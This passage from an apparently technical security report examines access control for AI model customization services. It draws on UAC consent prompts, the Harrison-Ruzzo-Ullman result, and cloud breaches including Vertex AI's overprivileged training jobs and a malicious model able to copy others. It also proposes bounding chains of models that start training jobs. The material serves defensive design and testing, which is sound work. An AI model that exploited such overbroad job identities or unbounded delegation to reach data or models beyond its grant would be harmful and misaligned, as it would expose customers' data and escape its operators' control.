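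The hospital's administrator may face a similar list when granting permissions to the training engineer. The provider should first check its documentation against its software by calling each operation without the listed permission, which should fail, and then with only that permission, which should succeed. It should also show the approval screen to a few dozen administrators and ask them what the engineer could do after approval. OpenAI's organization reader role would probably fail this second test because its holders can start training jobs. If most administrators answer wrongly, the provider should rewrite the screen or split the permission, since training administrators more would not fix a misleading name.

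### Windows prompts and the habit of consent

Asking for permission at the time of use can also fail if the system asks too often. For years, most people used Windows with full administrator rights, and Microsoft's *User Account Control* explains that developers wrote software that depended on those rights, often without meaning to. Windows Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC) to change this. Even an administrator's programs now normally ran with ordinary rights, and whenever a program needed more, Windows dimmed the screen and showed a consent prompt. Users were supposed to stop and judge each request.

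*User Account Control*, a 2008 post by Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, reported that people approved 89% of the prompts in Vista and 91% after its first major update. Microsoft worried that there were so many prompts that people were approving them out of habit. The rates alone don't prove this, because most programs that ask for more rights are honest, so the rates would be equally high if everyone read every prompt carefully. However, a person who has approved fifty prompts with no bad result has little reason to read the next one.

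Windows caused about 40% of UAC prompts, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Promises To Improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008). But the prompts also pressured other companies to fix their software. The number of programs and tasks that triggered them fell 78%, from 775,312 at Vista's release to 168,149 in August 2008. UAC may have done more good by pressuring developers than by informing users, since a program that no longer needs administrator rights is safer whether or not anyone reads the prompts.

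Microsoft reduced the number of requests in Windows 7, and Computerworld reported a promised cut of 29%. Under the new default, described in Microsoft's *User Account Control in Windows 7 Best Practices*, administrators saw a prompt only when a program from outside Windows needed more rights. At first, changing the UAC setting didn't itself cause a prompt, so malicious software might have turned the prompts off without anyone noticing. This raised the same question Saltzer and Schroeder asked about O'Hara. After public complaints, Microsoft agreed to require approval for changes to the setting (Prince, 2009).

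Suppose the hospital's release manager has to confirm every job, checkpoint and change of settings. Ten jobs with twelve confirmations each produce 120 prompts, and perhaps one of them concerns a download that nobody can reverse. The hospital's grant already authorizes the other 119 operations within limits, so the service can let them proceed and ask only about the download. To pass, a provider should show that:

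- most of the prompts an approver sees concern something irreversible or outside the usual pattern
- approvers refuse most of the plainly wrong requests that the security team plants among the real ones
- nobody can turn off the prompts without approval from a second person.

### Whether a permission can ever leak

A reviewer can test a service in all these ways and still not know whether some long sequence of permitted steps would give the security firm's analyst the right to download a model. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a program could answer such questions for every system. They described a system as an access table and a list of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes subjects and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a table cell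 that didn't have it.

They proved that no program can give the correct answer for every such system. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject in the table, and the symbol on the square becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
2. Another right marks the square that the machine is reading and the state it is in.
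3. Commands change these rights exactly as the machine changes its symbols, and create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape.
4. One particular right appears only if the machine stops.

No program can always tell whether that last right can leak. If one could, it could also tell whether any given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

The result rules out a single method that works for all systems, but people can still prove that a particular system is safe. The result also depends on users being able to keep creating subjects. If nobody can create anything, the table has a fixed size and a finite number of possible contents. The hospital's original table had three subjects, three objects and six rights, so there are 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, ways to fill it in. Searching them all would take a long time but would eventually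 finish.

Several restricted models allow creation and still have an answer:

| Model | Restriction | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Single-operation commands | Each command makes only one change to the table | Always decide, though it may take very long |
| Take-grant | Rights pass only along links marked "take" or "grant" | Decide in time proportional to the size of the system |
| Schematic Protection Model | Subjects have fixed types; types can't create one another in a loop, and one that creates its own type passes on no extra rights | Always decide |
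| Typed Access Matrix | Types can't create one another in a loop, and commands never remove rights | Always decide |

Harrison and colleagues found the first of these. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later corrected a mistake in the proof of how hard that case is. The restriction is too severe for a training service, because creating a model and making someone its owner already takes two changes. Jones, Lipton and Snyder published a take-grant system in 1976, and O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* credits it with the much faster answer. Sandhu published the typed models in 1988 and 1992 and includes both in his reading list, *The safety problem in access control*.

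Typed access control models suit customization best. An engineer can start a job, and a job can create a model, but a model can't create an engineer or start a job, so there is no loop. The provider should be able to list everyone who could ever download a given model. The list should leave out administrators the hospital has decided to trust, since they can grant almost anything and would make every permission look unsafe. The list covers only the written rules, so it would not have revealed sudo's bugs.

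If a service lets a customized model act as an agent that starts training jobs, each job can create a model that starts another job, with no fixed end. AgentCap requires each delegation to allow fewer further delegations than the last, which would stop the chain after a known number of steps. A provider that wants to let models train models should therefore set that number before it grants the permission.

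## How permission schemes failed in cloud services

In a cloud service, thousands of programs share the same storage, and each runs under an identity with its own permissions. One careless grant can expose millions of people's records, whereas a mistake in an operating system usually endangers one machine at a time. Regulators, researchers and the companies themselves have documented several such failures in cloud services, and model customization services run on the same kind of platform.

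### A firewall that could read customer records

In March 2019 an intruder copied Capital One's customer data from storage the bank rented from AWS. Insurance Journal's *Capital One Will Pay $80 Million Fine for Data Breach* (2020) reports that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

The excessive permission belonged to a web application firewall, a program that filters incoming traffic. According to the FBI's complaint, which the security company Snyk quotes in its analysis, the credentials for the firewall's role also gave access to some of the bank's storage folders, including credit card applications that a firewall has no need to read.

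Capital One didn't notice the breach for about four months, until an outsider emailed the bank. The requests came from a valid role with the right permissions, so the storage system allowed them. The bank's internal audit had missed "numerous weaknesses" in its cloud systems, according to Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020). When auditors did find problems, the board failed to hold managers accountable, Insurance Journal reported.

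The OCC (2020), a US bank regulator, imposed the fine because Capital One had moved to the cloud without an effective risk assessment and then corrected the deficiencies too slowly. The Federal Reserve gave the bank's board 90 days to write a plan for better controls, according to CIO Dive.

A customization service has many parts like that firewall, such as its website, job scheduler and billing system. The provider should sign in as each part and try to list and read customers' datasets, and the storage system should refuse everything that part doesn't need. The provider should also plant a decoy dataset that no job uses and raise an alarm if anything reads it, to catch requests that are authorized but have no legitimate purpose.

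### Training jobs with more access than their owners

The case closest to model customization involves Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for training and running models. The Hacker News (2024) reported two flaws in the platform, found by Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* explains that a custom training job runs code that the customer supplies. The job ran under a service agent, an identity that Google manages. By default, this agent could read and write all the storage in the customer's project and read every table in its data warehouse. Someone with only the permission to create custom jobs could therefore reach all that data. At the hospital, an engineer allowed to train on the discharge notes but not to read them could have read both those and the psychiatry notes.

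If P(u) is the set of permissions that person u holds, P(j) is the set that job j runs with, and u writes the job's code, then u can in effect use

P(u) ∪ P(j)

A reviewer who checks only P(u) finds one permission that looks harmless. The excess permissions are in P(j), which belongs to an identity that the customer didn't create and may never have looked at.

A job token for a single dataset makes P(j) much smaller, but the job still has to read the notes. If the engineer writes the job's code, that code can copy the notes into the output folder. The hospital's distinction between "train on" and "read" therefore holds only while the provider supplies the training program. When customers run their own code on the data, permission to train on it should count as permission to read it.

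The second flaw was that a deployed model ran under an identity that could read the storage for every deployed model in the project. A malicious model, perhaps one that a colleague had found on a public website, could copy all the others. It could also copy tuned adapters. Google had disabled the console's export button for those models, but the underlying storage system still allowed the download, which is a failure of complete mediation. Unit 42 demonstrated both flaws in its own test project, and Google fixed them.

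Similar problems then appeared in other parts of the platform. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026) showed that default settings in two Vertex AI services let users with few permissions take over service agents with many more. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes an AI agent whose default identity could read all the storage in the customer's project. Google revised its documentation and advised customers to replace the default identity with a narrow one of their own. This works for customers who read the advice, but fail-safe defaults would give every customer a narrow identity from the start.

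Another flaw from 2026 affected uploads. Unit 42 found that Google's upload software gave temporary storage a predictable name and didn't check who owned it. A stranger who had already claimed that name could receive a customer's model and replace it. Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March, and Google added random names on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April (The Hacker News, 2026). Random names make the storage location hard to guess, but only the ownership check confirms that the storage belongs to the customer.

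A provider can test for these problems by filling a project with decoy datasets and adapters, then running a hostile job and a hostile model that each try to read and write everything they can find. The job should be able to reach only its own dataset, base model and output folder, and the deployed model only its own weights. The provider should run the test with the default settings, since many customers will never change them. It should also confirm that the service checks who owns a storage location before writing to it.

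### A download link valid until 2051

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published some image-recognition models on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The download link contained a shared access signature, a signed token that lets anyone with the link use part of a storage account. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* shows how far the token exceeded its purpose:

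| | What the researchers needed | What the token allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The published models | The whole storage account |
| Operations | Read | Read, overwrite and delete |
| Expiry | A near date, with renewal | 6 October 2051 |

The account held 38 terabytes of private data, including passwords, more than 30,000 internal messages and backups of two employees' computers. Anyone with the link could also have replaced the published models with malicious ones. Microsoft (2023) found that the link had exposed no customer data.

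The researchers' first token expired on 5 October 2021, and the next day somebody extended it by 30 years. The expiry date made someone look at the permission again, but nothing stopped that person from choosing a long extension for convenience. A maximum lifetime therefore has to apply to renewals as well.

Administrators had little chance of noticing, because a user creates this kind of token on their own computer by signing it with the account's key. The cloud service has no record of the token, and the account still looks private. One of Microsoft's scanners found the link on GitHub, but the company's system wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm.

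Microsoft revoked the token within two days of Wiz's report in June 2023. It also corrected the scanner and extended another to flag tokens with excessive rights or distant expiry dates. Microsoft recommends a lifetime of an hour or less, but this token's was 30 years.

Microsoft said the token feature had no vulnerability, while Wiz advised against using account-wide tokens to share files with outsiders. Wiz seems right about the design, because an administrator can't revoke one of these tokens without changing the account's key, which also disables every other token signed with that key. Trend Micro later described overly permissive tokens in the release process for another Microsoft product, PC Manager.

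A customization service needs links for datasets and adapters, so it could easily repeat this failure. The provider should test that the service refuses to create a link to a whole project, a download link that also allows writing, or a link that lasts a year. The provider should then list every valid link, revoke one and confirm that the others still work.

### A stolen signing key and logs that cost extra

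In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, with ties to the Chinese government, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 individuals. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

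The group had stolen a signing key, which a service uses to sign the tokens that prove who a user is. Anyone who holds the key can make a valid token for any user it covers. Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts and intended to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced consumer keys by hand, stopped doing so after an outage that year, and had no alert for keys that were too old.

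The key should have given access only to consumer mailboxes. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun listing its consumer and enterprise keys in one place, but it hadn't adequately updated the software that had to distinguish between them. Enterprise mail therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, and the group could access almost any mailbox on the service.

The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had bought a premium licence that logged every access to its mailboxes, and had written its own rule to flag unusual entries. Few other victims, if any, had the log. When Microsoft turned it on for the Commerce Department, the department couldn't see earlier activity because Microsoft hadn't logged it for customers without the licence. Microsoft also lacked important records of its own. It investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group obtained the key and had confirmed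 none when the board finished its review.

Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June 2023, eight days after the State Department contacted it. The board recommended that cloud companies include security logs in their basic service, replace keys automatically, limit what each key can sign for and tie tokens to particular operations. It also described how Google records many of its tokens when it issues them. A forged token with a valid signature then fails because it has no matching record.

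This applies to the job tokens proposed earlier, since each system accepts a token based on its signature. Giving each customer a separate signing key would limit the damage from a stolen key to that customer. Checking every token against a central record would lose much of the speed of public-key tokens, but the provider could do it only for downloads and other operations it can't reverse.

One test is to sign one token for the hospital's data with the security firm's key and another with a retired key. The storage system should refuse both. Someone should then try to reconstruct a month of activity on an account in the cheapest tier, using only the logs the customer can see. Even a tier 2 customer needs to know who used its model, but a provider with five tiers will be tempted to reserve detailed logs for the upper ones.

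### One integration with access to hundreds of customers

Drift, a chatbot from the software company Salesloft, answers visitors on other companies' websites. Customers connected it to their systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. Drift held a token for each connection. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, attackers got into the company's code repositories between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

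From 8 to 18 August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from the Salesloft Drift app to copy customers' Salesforce data, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations (The Hacker News, 2025).

Cloudflare (2025), a network company that used Drift, reported that the attackers entered its Salesforce system on 12 August, explored it over several days, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. The text contained 104 of Cloudflare's own access tokens, so one stolen token could have led to many more. Salesloft revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't hear about the breach until 23 August.

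The theft was hard to notice because the requests carried valid tokens from an approved integration. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of network addresses, so a customer that had accepted Drift's token only from those addresses would probably have blocked the attackers.

Salesloft took Drift offline for 11 days, replaced its credentials, shortened sessions and reduced privileges. Cloudflare began replacing the secrets of all its connected services every week. The attackers copied the cases about 4.5 days after first entering Cloudflare's system, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance of falling within that period. But a replacement would have achieved little while the attackers could still fetch new tokens from Drift. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attackers got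 into its code account.

The hospital might hire a similar vendor to clean its discharge notes and upload them for training, and the vendor might do this for fifty hospitals. Each token should allow uploads to only one hospital's folder and work only from the vendor's machines. To test the machine restriction, the provider should copy a valid token to an unregistered machine and confirm that it fails. The provider should also work out what a thief could do with all the vendor's tokens. If the thief could download a hospital's model, the tokens are too broad.

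### Amazon's external IDs

A vendor like this can also expose one customer's data to another without any theft. Amazon calls this the cross-account confused deputy problem. The hospital creates a role in its AWS account that can read its notes, and lets the vendor's account use that role. A dishonest analyst at the security firm, which uses the same vendor, enters the name of the hospital's role in the vendor's settings as if it were the firm's. AWS allows the vendor to use the role because the hospital gave it permission, and the vendor gives the results to the analyst.

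Amazon's remedy is an external ID, which the vendor assigns to each customer and sends with every request made for that customer:

| Who asked the vendor | Role requested | ID the vendor sends | ID the role requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Hospital's | H-204 | H-204 | Allowed |
| Security firm | Hospital's | F-377 | H-204 | Refused |

The vendor has to choose the ID, though it doesn't have to be secret. If customers could choose their own, the analyst would enter H-204. The vendor can test this with two dummy customers by entering the first one's role under the second one's account. It should also try each role without an ID. If a role still works, its owner has forgotten to require an ID, and the vendor should refuse to connect to it.

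Even if Drift had used external IDs, they would not have protected its customers, because an attacker who controls the vendor's systems can send the right ID for every customer.

### How many cloud permissions go unused

Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 examined more than 680,000 cloud identities for a 2022 report and found that 99% had permissions they hadn't used for at least 60 days. In 2023, Microsoft reported that cloud identities used only 1% of the permissions granted to them. Both companies sold software for finding unused permissions, so they had an interest in reporting a large problem.

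The two figures also measure different things. An engineer who uses 99 out of 100 permissions could still be counted in Unit 42's 99%, although the privilege gap would be 0.01. Microsoft's figure corresponds to a gap of 0.99, but a single ready-made administrator role can produce a gap that large, because cloud platforms divide access into thousands of small operations and the role can include nearly all of them. Both figures are good evidence that excess permissions are normal, but they don't reliably show how dangerous the excess is.

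A review of unused permissions would probably have caught Capital One's firewall role and the Microsoft token's right to overwrite files. It might have missed the Vertex AI flaw, because training jobs read storage every day. If a project has 200 storage areas and its jobs read only one, the permission to read storage still counts as used and adds nothing to the gap between granted and used permissions. If the review counts each storage area separately, the gap is 199/200, or 0.995. A customization service should therefore measure use for each dataset and model as well as for each operation.

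### Which failures are most likely to recur

For a tiered customization service, the likeliest failures seem to be these, starting with the most likely:

1. Training jobs and models with too much access. This has already happened repeatedly on a major tuning platform. Every job needs an identity, and a broad one saves customers from error messages on their first day.
2. Download links that are too broad or last too long. Datasets and checkpoints are large, people share them constantly, and a link to a whole folder takes less effort than twenty links to single files.
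3. Logs reserved for higher tiers. No attacker or programming mistake is necessary, only a decision about pricing.
4. Integrations that hold tokens for many customers. The provider can narrow these tokens, but it has no control over how well each vendor guards them.
5. Internal components with access to customers' storage. The provider manages all of these itself and can test them before each release, so it has a better chance of catching the mistake.
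6. A stolen signing key. A provider has few such keys and can keep them in dedicated hardware, which makes theft difficult. It ranks last for likelihood but first for harm, because a thief could issue valid tokens for every customer in every tier.
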